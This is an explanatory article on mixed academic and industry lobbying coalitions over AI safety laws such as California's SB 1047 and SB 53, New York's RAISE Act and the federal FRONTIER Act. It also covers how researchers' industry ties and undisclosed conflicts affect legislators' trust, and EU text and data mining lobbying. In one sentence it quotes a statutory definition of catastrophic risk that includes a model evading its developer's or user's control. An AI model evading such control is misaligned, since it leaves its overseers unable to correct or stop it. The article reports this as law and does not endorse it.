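# Coalitions of academics and industry in lobbying over AI regulation, and their effect on safety rules

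## Who joins these coalitions, and which safety rules do they fight over?

Since about 2018, universities, individual researchers, library associations, startups, charities and large technology companies have signed the same letters and joined the same campaigns over artificial intelligence (AI) laws and over older areas of law that affect AI, such as copyright. Some of these campaigns sought lighter duties for AI developers, while others sought heavier ones. This lobbying began before the European Commission proposed the first comprehensive AI statute in April 2021 and before American states began to legislate on the most powerful AI models in 2024.

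A lobbying coalition is a set of organisations or people who stay separate but press a government for the same outcome on a particular measure. Some have a name, staff and dues and last for years, while others form only to sign one letter. In a mixed coalition, members have different kinds of interest, as when companies campaign with universities, libraries or charities. For example, a company may want to avoid a cost, while a professor may want to keep studying models that the company gives away.

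Coalition members do need a common frame, a description of the issue that the campaign wants others to adopt. Examples are "this bill is about innovation" and "this bill is about preventing disasters". Campaigns against AI rules have mostly used innovation and openness as frames. The openness argument concerns open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of these models (the numbers a model learns in training), though the training data and code may stay private.

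Scholars give a coalition academic legitimacy, the credibility a policy position gains when legislators see that scholars or universities support it. The corresponding worry is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry more than the public. Supporters of strict laws use the term for bills that lobbyists have weakened, while opponents use it for strict bills, arguing that the largest developers can afford to comply and their smaller rivals cannot.

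### What a campaign consists of

Much of this lobbying is done in writing. When Connecticut's legislature considered a broad AI bill, SB 5, in 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, opposed it at a committee hearing in March and asked the governor for a veto in May, but he signed it. CCIA's chief economist also estimated that the federal budget would be roughly $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode the states' AI rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

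Industry groups also spend money on advertising and elections. In late 2025, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against a New York state safety bill and texted residents about it. The San Francisco Public Press also describes Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it stays independent of the candidates) with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others.

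Proposing the wording of amendments is often the lobbying that matters most and the hardest to see. New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes changes she has negotiated in private, called chapter amendments. In California, officials declined to release the legislature's correspondence with industry over the state's 2025 safety law, so outsiders cannot tell who drafted which change. Public letters are poor evidence of who shaped a law. New York legislators received 79 letters on their bill, 73 of them in support, and the governor still had it rewritten.

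### Five ways for academics to take part

A university can join an association as a paying member or simply be listed as a member. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, includes both universities and companies. When such an association takes a position on a bill, the public may attribute that position to every member, though a university may have joined for research and its faculty may never have discussed the bill.

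Scholars who sign a letter speak only for themselves, and their university is listed only to identify them. Prominent computer scientists publicly supported each side in the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024.

Governments also ask scholars for advice. After he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom turned to a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their report on frontier models came out in June 2025, three months before he signed a successor law. Unlike signatories, advisers have a public mandate, but they may hold the same opinions and outside posts.

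Scholars may also receive research grants, free computing time, consulting fees, shares or a second job from a party with an interest in the law. Yann LeCun, who opposed SB 1047, was both a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. Philanthropies worried about AI risk fund researchers too, so scholars on both sides may have such ties. These ties are evidence of an interest, but it is much harder to establish whether they changed anyone's opinion.

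Library and research associations may also lobby for their own needs. European research libraries wanted a secure legal right to text and data mining, which means copying and analysing large bodies of text or data by computer, including to train AI. Software companies wanted the same right for their own products.

One person can fit several of these descriptions, and people move in both directions. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, has taught internet and intellectual property law at Georgetown and American University.

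### The duties in dispute

Most of the later campaigns concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Frontier safety requirements are legal duties on the developers of such models. The widest selection of them is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out clause by clause. A legislature can require a developer to:

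- Write a safety framework, follow it and publish it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a large developer explain which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it guards the weights against theft.
- Publish a report with each new model on its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks, with redactions for trade secrets and security.
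- Report safety incidents to the state. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, or 24 hours where death is imminent. Definitions matter more than deadlines here. In both states, the San Francisco Public Press found, late amendments made the theft of weights reportable only if death or injury follows, whereas under the FRONTIER Act any unauthorised access to the weights would count.
- Pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own framework.
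- Submit to independent verification, a harder test than an audit, because the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would reserve this for the very largest developers. The benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- Protect whistleblowers among its staff.
- Hold back a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, which the Secretary could renew only on a fresh finding.

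California's maximum penalty for breaching these duties is $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, and up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. In the FRONTIER Act it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms: the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, job losses or copyright.

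### Who has to comply

Legislators usually identify frontier models by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies. The common American threshold is 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications). A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. It was reportedly a midpoint between the 10^24 and 10^26 that the European Parliament and Commission wanted, according to Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*.

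Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is crude, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation by using better algorithms or distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. New York's legislature tried to cover distillation in its original bill by including any developer that spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold by regulation, but not lower it.

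Most of these laws also set financial thresholds. California's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its verification duty would apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period.

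Hardly any university laboratory comes near such figures. New York's original bill also exempted universities engaged in academic research, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Academics who opposed these bills on their own behalf therefore had to argue that the bills would affect them indirectly, chiefly because they rely on open-weight models that the regulated companies release.

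### The laws, and where they stand in December 2026

- The EU AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. The Act set August 2025 as the start of duties on general-purpose models and August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine their developers.
- California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it after ten major revisions. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and it never became law.
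- California's SB 53. Newsom signed Wiener's milder second attempt on 29 September 2025, with effect from January 2026, as the New York Law Journal (2025) reported. It was the first American state law on frontier safety to take effect.
- New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes that brought it close to SB 53. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. The final law has neither an outside audit nor whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.
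- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties wait until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.
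- The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. It is still a bill, and its sponsors are rewriting it.

The rewriting concerns preemption, a federal law's overriding of state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its drafters had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline with "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast reported that there was still no full text ten days later. Three other House members announced their own plan on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara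 Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Both plans have little time, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

The alliances around the federal bill are still shifting. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Nine organisations praised the July version, but CCIA was not among them. The older coalitions are easier to tell apart, and the table lists the main ones on both sides.

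| Coalition | Members | Shared argument | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and data mining, from about 2018 | Research libraries, universities, startups, software companies | Whoever may lawfully read a text may also analyse it by computer | EU copyright reform |
| Open-source developers, 2023 | GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION, Open Future | Openness serves science and competition | Duties on open models in the EU AI Act |
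| Opponents of SB 1047, 2024 | Large developers, venture capital firms, startups, the AI Alliance, some AI researchers | The bill would harm innovation and open-weight models | Defeat of SB 1047 |
| Supporters of SB 1047, 2024 | AI safety charities, the youth group Encode, other AI researchers | Severe risks call for binding duties | Passage of SB 1047 |
| Supporters of SB 53, 2025 | AI safety charities, Anthropic | Developers should be open about catastrophic risk | Passage of SB 53 |
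| Opponents of the RAISE Act, 2025 | The AI Alliance with its member universities, the business group Tech:NYC, groups with Andreessen Horowitz's backing | The bill would cost jobs and stifle innovation | Veto or amendment of the RAISE Act |
| Supporters of the RAISE Act, 2025 | AI safety groups, some startups and venture capital firms, independent experts | Early warning prevents disasters | Signature of the RAISE Act as passed |

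## Why does academic support carry weight with legislators, and how independent is it?

Most of the coalitions in the table above combine scholars or universities with organisations that have money at stake. The companies already had lobbyists and advertising budgets, so the scholars must have contributed something else, much of it credible information. A legislator voting on a safety bill usually cannot work out for herself whether it would slow research, so she has to decide whom to believe.

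### What an endorsement is worth

A legislator learns little when a company says a rule will do harm, because the company would say so even if the rule were harmless. She learns more from a scholar with no stake in the rule, who would probably have kept quiet if it were harmless.

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.30 that a bill harms research. Industry groups will say "harm" with probability 0.95 if that is true and 0.90 if it is false. Once she hears them say it, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives her a new estimate:

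(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 0.31

The figure before the division sign is the chance that the bill is harmful and industry says so. The figure after it adds the chance that the bill is harmless and industry says so anyway. She has hardly moved. An independent academic body says "harm" with probability 0.70 if the bill is harmful and 0.20 if it is not, which gives:

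(0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 0.60

Her estimate has doubled. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 3.5 for the academics and about 1.06 for industry. Expertise matters only to the extent that it increases that ratio. A company's engineers may understand frontier models better than any professor, but if the company would have issued its warning regardless, the warning still leaves her estimate at 0.31. If members of an independent body study the bill and raise no alarm, her estimate should fall to 0.14.

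Now suppose an industry association says the bill would harm research and lists a university among its members, though nobody asked the university about the bill. The association would have said the same without the university, so the legislator's probability that the bill harms research should still be 0.31. If she mistakes the statement for the university's own judgement, her probability rises to 0.60. The difference of 0.29 is borrowed credibility, and it is enough to change her vote if she opposes any bill that probably harms research.

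A legislator's suspicion protects her from false claims of academic support, but it also makes her discount real ones. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the association never asked the university, the statement brings her estimate to 0.39, even when the faculty have studied the bill for months. Scholars who did the work lose influence because associations have used other people's names carelessly.

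Some legislators want a professor's name as cover for a vote they have already decided on, and each party tends to rely on its own research. Alexander Furnas and two co-authors found in 2025 that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different papers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

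Tran and colleagues studied comments to federal agencies rather than to legislators, but their results bear on whether academics offer something that companies do not. They gathered 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, and used language models to identify the sources each commenter cited. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. About 40% of the research works that universities cited had an author from the same institution, compared with about 16% for businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

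Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any of this changed a rule. They cite a survey in which 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Why unlike groups take the same side

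Companies gain credibility from scholars, but that does not explain why the scholars join them. The economist Bruce Yandle gave one answer in a 1983 article about American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had the money to reward politicians who did. The two groups did not need to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

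Yandle was writing about groups that want a rule, but his reasoning also fits groups that want to stop one, such as a company and a professor who oppose the same AI bill for different reasons. Opponents of AI regulation have used the story too. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists and company heads who wanted regulation to keep out their rivals as the bootleggers.

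In *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (1995), a study of acid rain policy in Britain and the Netherlands, the Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer described discourse coalitions, groups of people who repeat the same storyline, a short account of what the problem is and what should follow from it. Members may never have met, may understand the storyline differently, and may work out their own interests partly by using it. "Openness" can work like this in debates over AI regulation. A startup founder may mean free inputs, a professor may mean experiments that others can repeat, and a campaigner may mean limits on the power of a few firms.

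"Regulation stifles innovation" is another such storyline. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage for signs of corporate influence on AI policy and found this narrative among those that most often accompanied such influence. They used articles about large global AI events and identified 27 established patterns of what they call corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good source for finding storylines but a poor one for judging whether a storyline changed anyone's vote.

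Regulatory capture is the most serious of the accounts and the hardest to establish. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, firms obtain regulation to protect themselves from competitors. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Successful lobbying for a good law is therefore not capture. Wei and colleagues use the term "academic capture" for cases where companies influence university scholars, who then influence officials.

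People with opposite aims appeal to capture theory. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Stigler to argue that the largest technology companies are likely to shape any AI statute meant to constrain them. He concludes that courts should mostly apply existing general law, such as fraud and injury law, rather than new AI statutes. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture.

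| Account | Why scholars and companies side together | Must companies have influenced the scholars? | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Each gains something different from the same outcome | No | Separate motives that existed before the campaign |
| Discourse coalition | They use the same storyline | No, though the storyline may shape what they want | The same phrases in use among groups with little contact |
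| Regulatory capture through academia | Companies have shaped what scholars study, believe or say | Yes | Company influence on scholars, their influence on officials, and a rule that harms the public |

A single campaign can fit more than one of these accounts, but they lead to different views of the scholars involved. A sincere "Baptist" may be wrong about a bill, and a legislator can debate it with her on its merits. If companies shaped her opinion, the legislator is hearing the companies' views through her.

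### How many scholars have ties to companies

Academic capture came up in 10 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024. Only agenda-setting (15) and direct advocacy (13) came up more often. The experts described companies that fund laboratories, endow professorships, pay to release professors from teaching and invite them onto advisory boards. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

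These are counts of what experts thought worth mentioning. The lead interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, so some may have named academic capture because it was on the list. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of these experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

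The best-known attempt to count academics' ties to industry is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants and awards from any of 14 large technology companies. It found such funding for 77 professors and none for 72. Funding for the other 118 could not be determined. The commonly reported figure of 52% is the share with company funding among the 149 professors whose funding was known. Of all 267 professors, 29% were found to have company funding, and the share would be 73% if every unknown case had it too.

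A wider count also included graduate fellowships and any past work for the companies, such as internships and consulting. On that count, 84% of the professors with known histories had a tie, equal to 47% of all professors. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics or fairness, 32 had a tie, one had none and the other 16 had unknown histories.

Later papers have made broader claims about academics' ties to large technology companies than the original counts support. Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, of which 10 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, describe that 59% as a share of papers in "top AI journals". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, write that the large majority of academic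 computer scientists have had funding or a job from a large technology company. The 2020 count supports that only for four elite universities, and only if the unknown cases resemble the known ones.

Gnewuch and Ruas themselves used a narrower measure. They checked the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for company funders. The share of papers with a company funder rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders appeared in about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The gap between 10% and 52% is mostly a difference in what the researchers counted. A professor who took one Google grant in 2012 counts toward the 52% for the rest of her career, but only her papers that acknowledge Google funding count toward the 10%. The 10% is also a lower bound, because authors do not always name their funders.

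Industry ties are also spread very unevenly among researchers, at least in the neighbouring field of social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. It counted recent funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment there, and joint work with their staff as ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any such tie on record, but 49% of the papers had at least one author with a recent one. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support.

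Scientists with three or more of these papers probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. This is partly because scientists who publish more have more co-authors, and a single company employee among them counts as a tie. It is still a problem for anyone assembling a public letter, because if AI research resembles social media research, the scientists whose names would most impress a legislator are also the most likely to have ties.

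Even scholars with no industry ties draw on a literature that companies have done much to write. Between 2020 and March 2025, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for papers from academic institutions, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Academics published more than twice as many papers (3,578 against 1,527) but collected fewer citations in total. The companies' lead was larger in research on safety and reliability. Papers can be cited without being endorsed, and company papers may draw attention because companies have models that no one else can study. But a professor who testifies about the risks of frontier models will often be relying on what the models' developers chose to publish.

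### Computing power, second jobs and partnerships

Much of what universities get from companies is access to computers and systems rather than money. Academics who study large models usually lack the computers to train them, and several experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that these academics therefore work with a company that has the computers, on questions useful to the company. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that critical research on a company's systems is close to impossible unless the company lets the researcher in, so academics who want to do such work have to accept a conflict of interest.

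A laboratory that builds its research on a free open-weight model has no grant to declare and may never have spoken to the developer. It would still lose if a safety law made the developer stop releasing models. This is a legitimate research interest that legislators should want to hear about, but it also makes the laboratory a less neutral witness. Suppose this dependence raises the chance that the laboratory calls a harmless bill harmful from 0.20 to 0.50. Its warning would then raise a legislator's estimated probability that the bill is harmful from 0.30 to 0.38, whereas an independent body's warning would raise it to 0.60.

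The closest tie between academics and industry is a joint appointment like Yann LeCun's, in which one person holds both a university post and a company job. Researchers have rarely counted these appointments separately. In their wider count of industry ties, Abdalla and Abdalla put a summer internship and a company vice-presidency in the same category. They describe the Vector Institute in Toronto in detail. Its faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at other companies, and it drew about a third of its funding from industry. They report that it had largely kept quiet about ethical problems with its funders' products. They say the funding may not be the reason, but they think it unreasonable to assume that the risk of losing a third of a budget has no effect.

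Companies also form partnerships with whole universities and research agencies. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, so a company helped fund research into the faults of products like its own. In March 2025 OpenAI started a consortium called NextGenAI, with $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models for 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. Administrators make these agreements. A professor may not know that her university has one, and a legislator cannot infer her opinion of a bill from it.

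Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study good practice, and non-profit groups and universities joined it. Some people from the non-profits came to think that they had no power there and that their association with it "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", according to press coverage quoted by Abdalla and Abdalla. The human rights organisation Access Now left in 2020, saying it had seen no change in the member companies' attitudes.

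### What scholars disclose

Legislators could allow for researchers' industry ties if they knew about them, and leading journals ask authors to disclose such ties. *Nature* asks for competing interests from the past three years, *PNAS* from the past four and *Science* from the past five. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the social media papers had a tie within the journal's disclosure period, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

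Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that editors with company ties in the relevant period handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and that none of the published papers mentioned those ties. The public records used to identify authors' ties contained only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs showed company funding. The share of papers whose authors have ties is therefore probably higher than 49%, though nobody can say by how much. However, the study covers social media research rather than AI, and it counts a tie to Google as relevant to a paper about X. Many authors may also not have thought of an old joint paper as a competing interest.

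Readers trust research less when they learn of a conflict of interest. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and a representative sample of the American public, and chose at random which respondents learned of a conflict. On average, a conflict cut trust in a paper's findings by 28%. In a separate estimate, they valued a conflicted paper at 61% of an otherwise similar one. Nobody has run the same experiment on legislators. They hear from many interested parties every week, so they may discount conflicted research more heavily, or they may be too busy to discount it at all. But the result suggests that a campaign benefits when an academic supporter's conflict goes undisclosed, because disclosure would reduce the weight of the academic's signature by roughly a third.

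The details of a disclosure matter, as well as whether a scholar makes one. In the same research, trust fell by about half when respondents learned that a company supplying data had the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when they learned that the company had given up that right, according to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*. A bare statement that "the author has received funding from" a company leaves out whether the company could review the results.

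Policy writing often has less disclosure than journal articles do. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 proposal by a group of prominent scholars, arguing that a policymaker might read it very differently if some authors' conflicts of interest were clear. The criticism applies more strongly to open letters, where signatories usually give a name, a title and a university. For the legislator in the example, the most useful line on such a letter would state who drafted it and whether the university, or only the professor, had agreed to it, because that information accounts for the difference between 0.31 and 0.60.

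Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is too weak a remedy, and that universities should end or sharply cut financial relationships with the companies they study. A university that did so would also lose access to the companies' models, data and computing time. They answer that legislators could require companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics. Google has itself treated funding as a reason to question published work. When a group called Campaign for Accountability published critical work about Google's payments to academics, Google questioned it on the ground that its rival Oracle had funded the group.

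### Does money change opinions, or find them?

These counts don't show whether a company changed any scholar's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies don't need to pay anyone to switch sides, because they can find and support people who already sincerely hold convenient opinions. A professor who has long believed in open science may well attract money from a company that gives its models away, and would have signed the same letter without it. Scholars funded by AI safety charities can make the same defence.

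Evidence from film reviews suggests that conflicts of interest sometimes have no effect. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, Dellavigna and Hermle examined reviews in newspapers and magazines whose parent companies also owned film studios. They matched reviewers by reported preferences, because a newspaper's critics might like a sister studio's films for reasons of taste, and found no bias in favour of the sister studios. This offers limited reassurance about AI policy, because any reader can check a review by watching the film, while almost nobody can check a claim that a vetoed bill would have harmed research.

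Even if the defence is completely right and no scholar has ever changed her mind for money, selection alone can mislead a legislator. Suppose a coalition can approach 20 scholars who judge independently, and each has a 0.20 chance of sincerely but wrongly thinking a harmless bill harmful. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.80²⁰, or about 0.99. The coalition can nearly always find a sincere professor to put forward, whether or not the bill is harmful, so that professor's appearance leaves the legislator's estimate of the probability that the bill is harmful at 0.30. She would learn much more from hearing how many of the 20 thought the bill harmful, which would be about 14 if it were and about 4 if it were not.

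Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that companies can also skew a whole body of research, without interfering in any single paper, by supporting scholars whose usual topics and methods tend to produce convenient results. In their sample, company ties were unusually common in research on how social media users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. They do not claim to show that funding caused this pattern. If something similar happened in AI, legislators would find plenty of research on some risks and little on others, even if every paper were honest.

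Researchers could test whether industry funding changes scholars' opinions or companies just fund scholars who already agree with them. The simplest test would compare what scholars said about AI regulation before and after their funding began. If companies only pick people who already agree, recipients' opinions should not change after the funding begins. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a company's research grant with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups are probably similar. Suppose 30% of each group opposed safety bills before the awards, and two years later 45% of the winners and 35% of the near-winners did. The five-point rise shared by both groups would reflect a general change in the field, and the winners' additional ten points would be the effect of winning. Meta and Google have run open competitions for research funding, so they should have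 ranked lists of applicants.

Another way to test whether grants change scholars' views is to compare companies that want different laws. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, while Meta co-founded an association that campaigned against SB 1047. If grants change views, scholars newly funded by Anthropic should move towards supporting binding rules, and those newly funded by Meta should move away from it. If the companies merely choose scholars with different views, the two groups should differ from the start and the gap should stay the same. Any shift would be hard to see in public statements alone, because a scholar may keep doubts private to protect a grant. Researchers could detect such doubts by comparing a group's answers to an anonymous survey with the statements it had signed publicly.

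The tobacco industry's relations with scientists became clear only when lawsuits opened its files. The files showed that the people choosing which research to fund, often lawyers, would refuse any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable files from technology companies, so they made no claim about what the companies intended.

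## Why did libraries and software companies lobby together on text and data mining?

European research libraries were campaigning for a legal right to mine texts by computer about four years before software companies set up the alliance that the libraries later joined. The libraries had already put their need for this right in writing, so the companies can hardly have persuaded them of it.

The dispute was about copyright, not AI safety. However, the exception that the allies won in 2019 later became the provision companies rely on to train commercial AI models in the European Union, and some of the same allies went on to lobby over the AI Act.

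### A right to read without a right to copy

Text and data mining begins with copying. A researcher who wants every mention of a gene in a million articles has to download the articles, convert them into a format that a program can handle, extract the relevant passages and look for patterns. Copyright law reserves copying to the rights holder, so a university that had paid for a journal could let its staff read every article without knowing whether they could lawfully mine them. The Association of European Research Libraries (LIBER) argued in a 2013 factsheet, *Text and Data Mining*, that "the right to read is the right to mine".

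Publishers offered licences instead. LIBER objected that libraries had already paid for access, that negotiating with every publisher case by case would never scale, and that nobody could sell a licence for the whole internet. A later version of LIBER's *Text and Data Mining* repeated the group's 2014 call for the journal publisher Elsevier to withdraw its mining policy. LIBER's *A Copyright Exception for Text and Data Mining* describes how the European Bioinformatics Institute mined 800,000 open-access papers for links between genes and inflammatory bowel disease. The institute found more than 6,000 relevant sentences in under a day, but it could not do the same with the rest of the literature.

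The libraries had their own reasons for wanting companies to have the right to mine too. About a fifth of the institute's users worked in industrial research, and many universities had a duty to work with industry. LIBER argued that nobody could define "non-commercial" clearly, and that limiting the right to non-commercial use would discourage firms from building the mining tools that researchers use. Its legal argument was that mining extracts facts, which copyright does not protect, and does not replace the original works.

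Companies had more to lose because the exception the European Commission proposed in 2016 covered only research organisations doing scientific research, which left software firms with no right to mine text and data. One committee of the European Parliament would have let startups mine until they were three years old.

Libraries and software companies had overlapping but different needs. Libraries mainly wanted to mine journals they had bought, which sat behind publishers' logins. Companies developing AI were at least as interested in public web pages, whose authors they had never dealt with. The wording "anyone with lawful access" covered both needs.

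### The alliance that Microsoft convened

The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE) launched in February 2017. BSA's *Innovative companies and startups unite to promote a better policy environment* (2017) introduced it as a coalition of companies and startups, backed by Allied for Startups and by BSA, the software industry's trade association. No library was among the founders. Research Libraries UK, the British university library society SCONUL and the library of University College London (UCL) had joined by 2020. LIBER joined in April 2021, two years after the copyright reform, although LIBER (2021) noted that it had worked with EARE throughout the reform.

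Microsoft's role became public gradually. EARE's launch announcement did not mention the company, and neither did LIBER's announcement that it was joining the alliance or the list of supporters in EARE's *Answer to WIPO's draft issues paper on intellectual property policy* (2020). EARE's *About us* now says that the alliance began with support from Microsoft, BSA and Allied for Startups, and EARE (2026), a position paper published that April, says that Microsoft convened it. The alliance has not published how much each backer paid. Anyone who wanted to sign its September 2017 letter had to write to an address at APCO Worldwide, a public affairs consultancy.

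Microsoft belonged to BSA, so its interest in the reform was public. But a member of the European Parliament who read the name "Alliance for Research Excellence" in 2018 would probably have pictured universities, and borrowed credibility of this kind misleads legislators. The libraries' motive was genuine and predated the alliance. The companies added organisation, staff time and a name that put research first.

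### Who signed the letters, and what they wanted

The allies published a series of open letters while the reform went through the EU institutions. Each named a different mix of signatories:

| Letter | Signatories | Universities, libraries and other research bodies | Technology and startup associations | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 21 | 10 | 6 | A right to mine for anyone with legal access, for any purpose |
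| March 2018 | 28 | 13 | 7 | The same, with limits on contracts and technical locks |
| November 2018 | 14 | 3 | 10 | Make the exception for everyone mandatory |
| February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 4 | The same |

The other signatories included digital rights groups, a market research association and the open-access publisher Frontiers. Microsoft signed none of these four letters in its own name.

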